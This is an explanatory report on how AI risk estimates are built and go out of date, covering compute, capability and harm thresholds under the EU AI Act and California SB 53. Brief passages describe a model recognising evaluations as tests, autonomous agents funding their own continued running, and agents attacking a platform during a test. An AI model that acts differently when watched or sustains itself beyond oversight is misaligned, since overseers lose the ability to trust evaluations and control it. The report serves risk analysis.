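# Keeping AI risk estimates valid as the technology changes

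## What an AI risk estimate contains and how it goes out of date

An AI risk estimate puts numbers on how likely a given harm from artificial intelligence is and how large it would be. Companies can use these estimates when deciding whether to release a system, and regulators can use them too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model "systemic" risks using "state of the art" methods. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that such rules mostly leave the method open. Their paper, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, covers catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks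 or biological weapons, and parts of the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control.

An AI risk estimate describes risk in a world with the AI systems of a particular date. Developers replace those systems every few months, sometimes with a new way of building or using them, so an estimate that was reasonable in spring can be wrong by autumn even if nobody made a mistake.

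### Scenarios, likelihoods and harms

Much of the work on AI risk starts from a definition that two engineering consultants published when nuclear power was the contested technology. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer to "what can go wrong" is a scenario, one path from a source of danger to a harm. The analyst lists the scenarios in a table, one to a row, with a likelihood and a measure of damage beside each. The whole table is the risk. In symbols:

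R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI, treating risk as the combination of the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse and the severity of their outcomes.

Engineers often use a shorter definition. *Definition of Risk*, a page in the online textbooks of the Dutch university TU Delft, defines risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, which gives an expected loss in, for example, euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick found the multiplication misleading. A one-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and the certainty of one death both come out at one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike. They preferred to define risk as probability *and*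 consequence, and to draw a curve showing how likely the damage is to reach each level.

For AI the multiplication survives as a working tool. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, calculate the risk in a scenario as a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

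For misuse, they split the frequency again, into the number of people or groups who might attack and the number of attempts each makes in a year. They put ranges into the formula instead of single numbers, then compute the product many times with values drawn at random from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). This produces a spread of possible losses rather than only an average, so it can support claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". They concede that the spread probably understates extreme outcomes, because the experts' ranges express uncertainty about an average, and a few enormous events can fall far outside those ranges.

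As an invented example of the formula, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of ransomware attack (locking up a victim's data and demanding payment) five times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. That makes 500 attempts, 10 successes and $10 million in losses a year. Now suppose the groups get a capable AI system, 20 more groups join in, each group makes ten attempts a year, and the success rate rises to 3%. The annual loss is then $36 million, 3.6 times as much, although none of the inputs more than doubled.

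### Baseline, uplift and where capability fits

The $10 million in that example is the baseline risk, the risk when nobody uses AI. The extra $26 million is the uplift. People also use "uplift" for the change in a single term, such as the rise in the success rate from 2% to 3%. Murray and colleagues take their baselines from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and have specialists check them.

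Risk can't always be compared with a baseline without AI. Loss of control has no such baseline, since without AI there is nothing to lose control of. For misuse, Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks made without language models to become steadily harder to get, because attackers are building AI into their operations in ways that outsiders can't see. Eventually the only way to measure uplift may be to recruit volunteers and compare how they do with and without the AI.

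Analysts usually can't observe the uplift in the real world either. They infer it from a risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for a term they can't measure directly. The usual choice is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that anyone can use to score an AI system. Murray and colleagues consider experiments with human participants more comprehensive, but those are expensive, and their results apply to one model, which may be obsolete by the time they are available. Benchmarks are cheap and can be reused on the next model.

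Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the likelihood that the danger turns into actual damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowing boat than in the *Queen Elizabeth*. An AI system's skill at finding software flaws is also a hazard. The risk depends on who has access to the system, whether they want to attack, which targets they choose and how fast those targets repair their software, so a high benchmark score does not by itself mean a high risk. Touzet and colleagues accordingly treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than as its output, where a risk model is the explicit structure that turns assumptions and evidence into an estimate.

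A risk estimate is unlikely to last if it tracks only capability. A large jump in capability can leave risk almost unchanged if defenders make use of it before attackers do. Risk can also rise without any new capability, for example when ten times as many people gain access to the same system.

### What a new paradigm can break

Here, a technological paradigm means a dominant way of building or using AI systems. For some years, developers mainly trained ever larger models on more data. Then came reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem in writing before they reply. Agents use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and developers now run many of them together. A paradigm change can undermine several parts of a risk estimate, and the correction needed depends on which part is affected.

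The mildest way for a risk estimate to go out of date is a parameter change, in which its numbers become wrong but its structure remains usable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reported in July 2026 that new AI cyber capabilities had abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. It also describes models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. An analyst whose ransomware scenario contains the step "find a way in" has to estimate that step again, but can keep the scenario, its steps and the formula. The new estimate could be higher or lower, because attackers can't use flaws that defenders find and fix first.

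Parameter changes can still be large, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. For example, Jackson and colleagues note that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success once the previous ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the chance for every step rises to 60%, the attack succeeds almost 8% of the time. An analyst who updates only the step with a new benchmark result will miss most of that increase.

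A new paradigm can also change what a test score means while the score still looks normal. Casper and Mindermann describe an evaluation of Claude 4.6, a 2026 Anthropic model that can reason in writing before it answers. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found a large amount of text in which the model identified the situation as a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations therefore could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A tool-using agent's score can also depend substantially on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, so the same underlying model may earn quite different scores in two set-ups. The scenarios in a risk estimate may remain valid after such changes,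 but rerunning the old test won't help until somebody has worked out again what it measures.

A path to harm that is missing from the table is a worse problem. Murray and colleagues knew in December 2025 that they were leaving some out. Experts had suggested that AI might produce wholly new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with a self-spreading AI "worm". Murray and colleagues favoured attacks with a long history. They judged this defensible for the following 12 months because they thought novel scenarios would likely make up a fairly small part of the whole during that time.

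That judgement may still prove right, but the novel scenarios are no longer just hypothetical. Casper and Mindermann point to Conway and Moltbook, projects in which agents act with a high degree of autonomy and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. These few cases don't establish what share of total risk such events make up, but they show where the formula fails. "Number of attackers times attempts per attacker" counts people or gangs who decide to attack somebody. When a shifting group of agents divides up the work, it is not obvious what to count, or whose decision counts as an attempt. This is a structural change, meaning that the formula itself is wrong and better numbers cannot fix it. It is also easy to overlook, because the old formula still produces a total.

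The remaining weak point is exposure, meaning how much people use a system and where. Casper and Mindermann report that the deployment of agents increased sharply during 2025, and that in early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. A hundred incidents a month among one million agents is ten times the rate of a hundred among ten million. If use grows tenfold and the rate of harm per agent halves, total harm still rises fivefold. Growth alone is a parameter change, but the change becomes structural when people move agents out of a chat window and into their email and bank accounts, because this opens paths to harm that the old table may not contain.

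### Why reactors and aircraft are easier

Nuclear and aviation engineers estimate risk in much the same way but have far less of this trouble. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues explain that this was possible because people who build reactors or aircraft can specify in advance most of the ways these machines can fail, and can set bounds on those failures. A pump, for example, has a design, a job and a service record. The US aviation regulator can require that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

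AI developers have no comparable list of parts. Touzet and colleagues describe current systems as the product of optimisation over data in billions or trillions of dimensions, rather than an assembly of components that a person designed and can interpret one by one. An analyst therefore has little basis for predicting how the system will fail.

The older industries never had a complete list of scenarios either. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that the possible scenarios are infinite and any analysis is finite, so the real danger lay in whatever the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row labelled "other" to the table and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. Some evidence is always available, because any scenario that had already happened would have its own row, so nothing in the "other" row has happened yet. This reasoning is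 sound for a fleet of reactors that changes slowly, where each year without an unlisted accident is informative about the next, but it is much weaker for AI, where much of the accident-free record comes from systems that people have stopped using.

Jackson and colleagues name three features that set AI apart from the technologies of traditional safety-critical industries:

- **An open-ended capability space.** AI systems are so general that new kinds of failure emerge which are hard to list beforehand.
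- **Rapid capability scaling.** Continuous improvement in the underlying systems can suddenly shift the probabilities of harm.
- **Sociotechnical dependence.** Outcomes depend heavily on how people behave and on the conditions in which they deploy the system.

Risk in aviation and industrial plants also depends on people, since pilots and plant operators make mistakes. But they work within systems whose purpose and limits are already fixed. Users of a general-purpose AI system keep finding new purposes for it, so the social conditions change along with the technology.

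### Specific enough to check, general enough to last

Making an estimate vaguer can keep it from going out of date, but it also makes the estimate nearly worthless, because no evidence could show it to be wrong. "AI will significantly increase cybercrime", for example, will probably survive any change of paradigm. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason to use numbers. If a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage and the yearly loss figures, gathered by a consistent method, show no effect, its builders know that they have to review it.

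An analyst who predicts a tenfold increase, however, has to commit to a type of attacker, a target, a method, a sequence of steps, and a test result taken as evidence for each step. Murray and colleagues found that their scenarios needed a high level of detail before anybody could credibly estimate them, and they gave up some breadth to get it. Jackson and colleagues list the assumptions that go into such a model, including how often attackers try, how much expertise each step takes, how well defences work and how far an AI capability translates into practical help. Any of these assumptions can become false when attackers, defenders or AI systems change, so an estimate that contains more of them will go out of date sooner.

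Coarser estimates tend to stay valid for longer. An expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything known about how often such hackers succeed, by whatever route. An estimate for one particular route goes out of date when attackers switch to another. Participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that extra detail was worth having when the data are so sparse, and thought order-of-magnitude estimates were a more realistic aim. However, a coarse estimate can't show which step AI has made easier, or where a defender should spend money.

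Slow evidence about real losses makes this conflict worse. By the time a year of loss figures is available, the systems the estimate described may already be out of use. Murray and colleagues also warn that AI capability and the loss figures are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a change in losses to any particular level of capability.

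## Choosing what to measure: computing power, capability or harm

A limit on AI risk can be set in terms of computing power, capability or harm. Lawmakers in Brussels and California have used computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. AI companies mostly base their own limits on what a system can do. Regulators of nuclear reactors and aircraft limit harm itself, for example the yearly chance of a serious accident. Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure but the least directly related to harm, so a new way of building AI can change how much danger a given number of operations implies. Nobody can directly observe a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, but a limit on that chance keeps its meaning however engineers build the system.

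### Computing power

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The main criterion is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They are hard to establish directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point). Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). California's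 Senate Bill 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, to determine which models it covers.

The EU presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act provides ways to correct both errors. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

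Counting the operations is fairly simple for an ordinary language model. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the EU threshold. Doubling both gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. Erben and colleagues also describe a method that estimates the total from how many chips ran, for how long and how intensively.

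Developers can calculate how much computing power a model's training will use before they begin, whereas tests of the finished model have to wait. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to the initial training run. In principle, outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. But an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* complains that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about computing power.

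Training compute was a reasonable stand-in for capability because of scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers found between the amount of computation used in training and the resulting model's performance. For years developers followed much the same method, with a bigger model and more data each time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT model from OpenAI was about a hundred times larger than the one before. As long as developers all used the same method, models trained with more compute were generally more capable.

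Reasoning models weakened the link between training computation and capability, because the extra computation they use to answer a question isn't counted in the training total. Two users can get quite different performance from the same model, with the same legal status, because one of them pays for longer reasoning.

Reinforcement learning causes a different difficulty, because someone has to decide how much of the computation counts as training. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Much of the computation goes into producing attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering users. Erben and colleagues would count everything that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They also discuss distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on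 a large model's outputs. The small model picks up some of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the operations, so the total depends heavily on whether the large model's training counts too.

Even with perfect counting rules, operations may add more ability when used in one way than in another. For example, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the GPT series. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage after initial training on large amounts of data, and had applied it to a smaller model. Transformer reports that on the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed some 10²⁷ operations for initial training alone. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller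 model from Anthropic.

A limit set between the training compute of GPT-4.5 and that of GPT-5 would have covered the older model but not its successor. The exact totals are uncertain, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the upward trend, so computing power may still matter. But a limit that can put two consecutive flagship models in the wrong order is a poor measure of danger. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) questions whether training compute is a sufficient criterion of risk, or even a necessary one. If it isn't sufficient, some harmless models will exceed the limit and their developers will have to do unnecessary paperwork. A much worse problem arises if it isn't necessary, because some dangerous models will then fall below the limit.

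### Moving the EU line

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the computing-power threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which avoids reopening the whole law. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for a change.

Better algorithms and cheaper, faster hardware can call for opposite changes to a computing-power threshold, depending on its purpose. If the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of ability, it should come down as algorithms reach that level with fewer operations. But a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models of the day should go up as hardware lets more developers cross it. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because every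 gain in efficiency makes it harder to track a fixed level of ability by counting operations. The Commission also says the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models.

By that standard the threshold is now too low. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice was drafted on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law. The site also cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an MLex article, reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments on the matter in September 2025.

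No delegated act appears to have changed the compute threshold by late November 2026. In April, the Commission still had not committed to an update, and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the consolidated text still gives 10²⁵. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' summary of the main changes, covers postponed deadlines and new prohibitions but does not mention the threshold.

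The threshold still dates from 2023, although a procedure for updating it has existed from the start. Raising it would free many unremarkable models from duties they probably don't need, but it would also make it easier to miss a small, heavily post-trained model that becomes dangerous when it can use plenty of computation to answer. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, before reasoning models arrived.

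### Capability

A capability limit avoids this trouble because it concerns what the system can do, however its developer used the computing operations. Most such limits are in companies' own safety frameworks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the 2026 workshop paper, compares the limits for cyberattacks. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, one way for a model to reach the "High" level is by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, described "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks".

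Both sentences are hard to apply to a real case. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to spy on targets such as government agencies and technology companies, and that the AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations on its own. People still did some of the work, so it is unclear whether the operation was "end-to-end". The victims presumably had defences, but whether they were "reasonably hardened" is a matter of opinion, especially after a successful break-in.

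It is also unclear whether the campaign fits Anthropic's wording. Spies copy data and usually leave the victim's systems running, so the campaign was arguably not "destructive". But the policy's own examples of what would count included "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions", which fairly describes espionage. Honest readers could disagree, and a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to prefer the more convenient conclusion.

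"Significantly enhance" also requires a comparison. In Amazon's framework, the test is whether the model would help a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, beyond what other publicly available research or tools already offer. This is easier to test, because an experimenter can give one group the new model and another group everything else. But as free AI tools improve, the same wording allows more dangerous models. Once those tools are nearly as good as a new model, the new model adds little, so it can stay under the limit even if it is more dangerous than a model that would have crossed it two years earlier.

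Other companies use different measures. Microsoft's framework covers help for attackers of low to medium skill. Meta starts from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud or automated attacks on hardened networks. When Jackson and colleagues made their comparison, xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on a "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but didn't specify a threshold. A model that exceeds one company's threshold could therefore fall below another's, or be subject to no threshold at a third.

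Jackson and colleagues find that these thresholds typically lack grounding in specific threat models, accounts of who attacks whom and how. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people know when they are approaching one. Developers can't measure how close a model is to a threshold defined by a word like "significantly", whereas they can calculate that a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations is at 80% of the EU's computing-power threshold.

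Capability limits remain fairly valid when the way AI is developed changes. A working attack on a hospital's network is equally harmful whether the model learned to produce it from more training data or from reinforcement learning. The tests need replacing, since systems eventually score too high for a given test to tell them apart, but the framework's wording of the limit can stay the same.

The sentence does need to specify how much effort the model may use, and this matters more now that developers can buy performance with computation at answering time. Take an invented model that finds a serious, previously unknown software flaw in one out of every 1,000 runs. If each run is independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is:

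1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a task on each independent run, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is about 1%, so a tester would probably conclude that the model can't do it. In 10,000 runs the chance is over 99.99%, and an attacker who could afford that many would conclude that it can. OpenAI's top level for cyber risk, "Critical", refers to a "tool-augmented model", which makes clear that tools count. A usable limit would also have to specify the number of attempts, the computation per attempt and the number of copies working together. Otherwise, the limit would shift whenever computation got cheaper, even if nobody had decided to change it.

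### Harm

Nuclear regulators limit the probability of an accident. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of safety rules across industries, reports that US operators must show that the risk of core damage stays below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 10,000 for each year that a reactor runs, and that the risk of a large release of radioactivity stays below 10⁻⁶. Aviation rules similarly limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. These limits don't depend on the design of the reactor or the engine, so regulators can keep them through several generations of technology.

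However, nobody can check compliance with such low limits by waiting for accidents. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of non-stop flying. After n trials without an accident, the highest accident rate compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. To show from experience alone that the risk of core damage is below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, an operator would need some 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. Engineers instead calculate the risk from how often pumps, valves and people fail, so a harm limit only works together with a risk model.

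That is a serious weakness for AI because, as Jackson and colleagues stress in their workshop paper, nobody can yet set bounds on the ways the most advanced systems fail. A developer could accept the 10⁻⁴ limit and still have no reliable way to tell whether a model meets it.

Senate Bill 53 contains only part of a harm limit. Under its definition of catastrophic risk, developers must assess a harm only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition doesn't set a maximum probability, so it gives no basis for accepting a plan that leaves a one-in-a-million yearly chance of such a catastrophe and rejecting one that leaves a one-in-100 chance.

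Adding a probability to a harm limit would require choosing a unit, so a change of paradigm can affect even this kind of limit. A reactor-year is a natural unit because a reactor stays in one place for decades and does one job, but a "model-year" could cover a model with a thousand users or one that runs as ten million agents. If each of ten developers has a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the public faces a yearly chance of about one in 100. A limit per model would also allow more total risk as developers released more models. A limit on the total risk to the public avoids this, but someone would have to divide the allowed risk among competing companies.

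Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they stay within that limit, while AI companies mostly governed themselves. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments aimed to define the thresholds at which AI risks would become severe without mitigation, but at the start of 2026 Jackson and colleagues could find no single authoritative and universally accepted set. Governments have been late before, as when the United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major dams had failed.

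### False precision

Many people object to a numerical harm limit for AI because the number would look like a measurement when it is mostly a chain of guesses. Errors in those guesses can compound. Suppose a risk model multiplies five factors, and each could be wrong by a factor of two. If all five errors go the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 32, so an estimate of one in 5,000 could mean a true risk anywhere from about one in 160,000 to one in 160. If the limit is one in 1,000, the developer passes, but the estimate can't show whether the true risk is above or below the limit. Worse, a developer who wants to pass only has to lower each of the five factors a little.

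A verbal limit still depends on these guesses. Whoever decides that a model provides no "significant" help to attackers has also guessed how many attackers there are and how good their alternatives are, but hasn't written the guesses down, so nobody can dispute them one by one. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative and to account for uncertainty. One way to do this is to apply the limit to the pessimistic end of the range instead of the best guess. In the example, the developer would fail until better evidence had narrowed the range. This gives responsibility for reducing uncertainty to the party best placed to do it, which seems right, although it also gives that party a reason to report ranges that are too narrow.

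British nuclear regulators rely less on numerical limits. Operators must reduce risk as far as is economically and technically feasible, and show that the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator judges each plant individually. This approach is attractive for AI because it needs relative estimates more than absolute ones. If risk is the product of several factors, a safeguard that halves one of them halves the total risk, even if the estimates of the other factors are badly wrong. But a company could do everything feasible and still leave a risk that no sensible public would accept, so the method also needs an upper limit on risk.

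An outright ban does not require a risk estimate. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as intolerable at any probability, and the workshop paper describes attempts to draw similar "red lines" for AI. A ban must still define what it prohibits. For an AI system this will usually be a capability, which raises the same arguments about what "significantly" and "reasonably hardened" mean.

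### Combining the quantities

Existing laws combine these measures. In Senate Bill 53, the number of operations determines which models the law covers, and the definition of harm determines what their developers must assess. In the EU, the number of operations creates a presumption that evidence of capability can rebut. When deciding whether to designate a model below the threshold, the Commission can also consider how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission, proposes a way to measure this, because some risks, such as those from biased outputs, matter mainly when a model is widely used.

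The main reason to combine the three measures is that they take different amounts of work and become available at different times. A developer knows the operation count before training starts. Capability tests need a model to test, and an estimate of harm needs the test results plus information about attackers, victims and defences. It therefore makes sense to use the operation count to decide which developers to examine, and the other two measures to decide what those developers may do. Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds on roughly these grounds, as the best available indicator before deployment and a way of choosing models for closer scrutiny. The danger is that a model below the compute threshold never gets the later tests. The Commission's power to designate models is meant to prevent this, but it can only work if someone notices the model first.

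The quantities also need a connection, so that a change in one leads to a change in the others. The Bayesian network that Jackson and colleagues propose for setting thresholds is one way to build it, but simple multiplication is enough to show the idea. Take the invented ransomware example again, with 120 criminal groups that each make ten attempts a year, at a cost of $1 million per success. Suppose a regulator decides that losses must not exceed $50 million a year. With 1,200 attempts, the highest acceptable success rate is:

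$50 million ÷ (1,200 × $1 million) ≈ 4.2%

That is a capability limit, which the regulator derived from a harm limit. A developer can compare test results with it if someone has worked out how test scores translate into real success rates. Suppose cheap agents then allow each group to make twenty attempts instead of ten. The acceptable success rate drops to about 2.1%, although the harm limit hasn't changed and each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. If the regulator keeps the 4.2% limit, it is allowing $100 million in losses a year, twice what it decided was acceptable.

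## Listing the ways harm could happen, including new ones

A limit on total harm protects people only if the estimate behind it includes all the important ways harm could happen. In the ransomware example, estimated losses of $36 million a year are below the regulator's limit of $50 million. Suppose AI agents also make possible another kind of attack that costs $20 million a year and is missing from the list. True losses are then $56 million, above the limit, but the estimate is still $36 million, because leaving a scenario off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

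More careful work on the listed scenarios can't correct for one that was left out. Errors in their numbers can be too high or too low and may partly cancel out, but an omission always lowers the total. The uncertainty range doesn't account for omitted scenarios either. A Monte Carlo simulation might turn the ransomware estimate into a range of $20 million to $60 million, but that range reflects only uncertainty about ransomware, and drawing another million random values would only make its endpoints more precise.

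For this reason the total tends to be a lower bound on the risk, though it could exceed the risk if an analyst set some probabilities too high or counted the same losses under two scenarios. But published scenarios leave a lot out. Touzet and colleagues found that they tend to concentrate on a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually don't cover the whole chain of events from the source of danger to the harm.

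A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that assessors who want a manageable argument can end up describing a narrower use than the system will have in practice. The assessment then omits any risk outside that description, even though nobody has shown that the risk is small.

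### Starting from the system instead of a list of attacks

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, try to make omissions rarer by changing where the search begins. Analysts commonly begin with the attacks and accidents that people already worry about. In this framework, which adapts the probabilistic methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries, they begin with the AI system itself. They go through its properties, or "aspects", one at a time and consider what harm each could contribute to. The aspects fall into four categories:

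- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning, learning or using software tools.
- Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable serious harm, for example in cybersecurity, biology or human psychology.
- Affordances are the system's inputs, configuration and surroundings, including its tools, its speed and who has access to it.
- Impact domains are where the harm ends up: individuals, society or the biosphere.

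These categories divide into ten groups and about 60 aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues list individual hazards under the aspects only as examples, so assessors have to add the hazards that fit the system they are examining. They can borrow from catalogues of hacking techniques and incident databases, consult specialists, or sort through suggestions from a language model.

For each aspect, the assessors suppose that it reaches the highest level plausible for the system while the rest of the system stays fixed. They look for thresholds at which a gradual improvement makes a new kind of harm possible. In more thorough assessments, they also examine combinations of aspects. For example, a system with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a company's computers could plan an attack that it could not plan if it lacked any one of these.

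Assessors have to consider the harm a system could cause by doing something well and by doing it badly, which Wisakanto and colleagues call competence-based and incompetence-based hazards. One of their examples of competence is a system whose wide knowledge leads to an effective new scam, which criminals use a handful of times to steal about $20 million. An example of incompetence is a system that helps manage a nuclear power plant with a mistaken picture of cause and effect. They expect competence to produce the larger harms. Competence-based hazards are also harder to assess, because standard tests measure whether a system fails at its task, and a harmful success can look like a good result. Some of the worst hazards combine the two, as when a system plans very well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

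Once they have found a hazard, the assessors trace how it could lead to harm. They work forwards from an aspect by considering what could happen next. For example, strong reasoning could let a system exploit a software flaw, and the break-in could disrupt a power grid. They also work backwards from a harm by considering what would have had to happen first. Manipulating a whole society would require advanced psychological modelling, which would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. The backward search can find routes to harm that the forward search missed, including some that begin with an aspect nobody had thought dangerous.

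### From a scenario to a grade

For a simple misuse scenario, Wisakanto and colleagues break the probability into three parts:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance of harm once somebody has misused the capability. With invented values of 50%, 1% and 10%, the result is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

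Assessors place each estimate in a band that covers a factor of ten, such as one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so they don't have to defend an exact figure. Eight such bands run from near-certainty down to one in 100 million, and a ninth is for practically impossible events. Each estimate applies to a stated period, such as one year or five.

Severity has bands too, but these are wider. The lowest band covers a 20-fold range of deaths, and the second highest covers more than a 100-fold range. The scale also has equivalents for other kinds of damage, such as financial losses and unemployment. A lookup table converts likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. The last column below gives the risk level for the one-in-2,000 scenario at each severity.

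| Severity | Minimum deaths | Comparable event | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash | 2 |
| Tragic | 20 | A plane crash | 3 |
| Severe | 700 | The 9/11 attacks | 4 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War | 5 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War | 6 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war | 8 |

Like other coarse estimates, broad bands rarely need revising. If a new AI model raises a probability from one in 5,000 to one in 2,000, the grade stays the same. But a real change can go unnoticed. If each of the three terms in the formula rises by half, the probability becomes about 3.4 times as high, and the grade may still not change.

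The assessment ends with a report card that shows a risk level for each of the ten groups of aspects. It also sorts the scenarios by the kind of damage they would do to society, such as a breakdown of government or a failure of critical infrastructure. A group with several scenarios gets the highest risk level among them, so that minor scenarios don't dilute a serious one. Using the highest level also avoids double counting, since the categories overlap on purpose and the same scenario may appear under several aspects.

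The report card shows the highest risk level of any single scenario, which can be lower than the level for all the scenarios combined. Ten independent scenarios with a one-in-2,000 chance each have a combined chance of about one in 200, which is one band higher. If each would be "devastating", the risk level for the ten together should be 6, but the card would show 5. So even a complete list can produce too low a grade, and the gap grows as assessors find more scenarios. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, however, the highest estimate goes on the card, which pushes the grade up.

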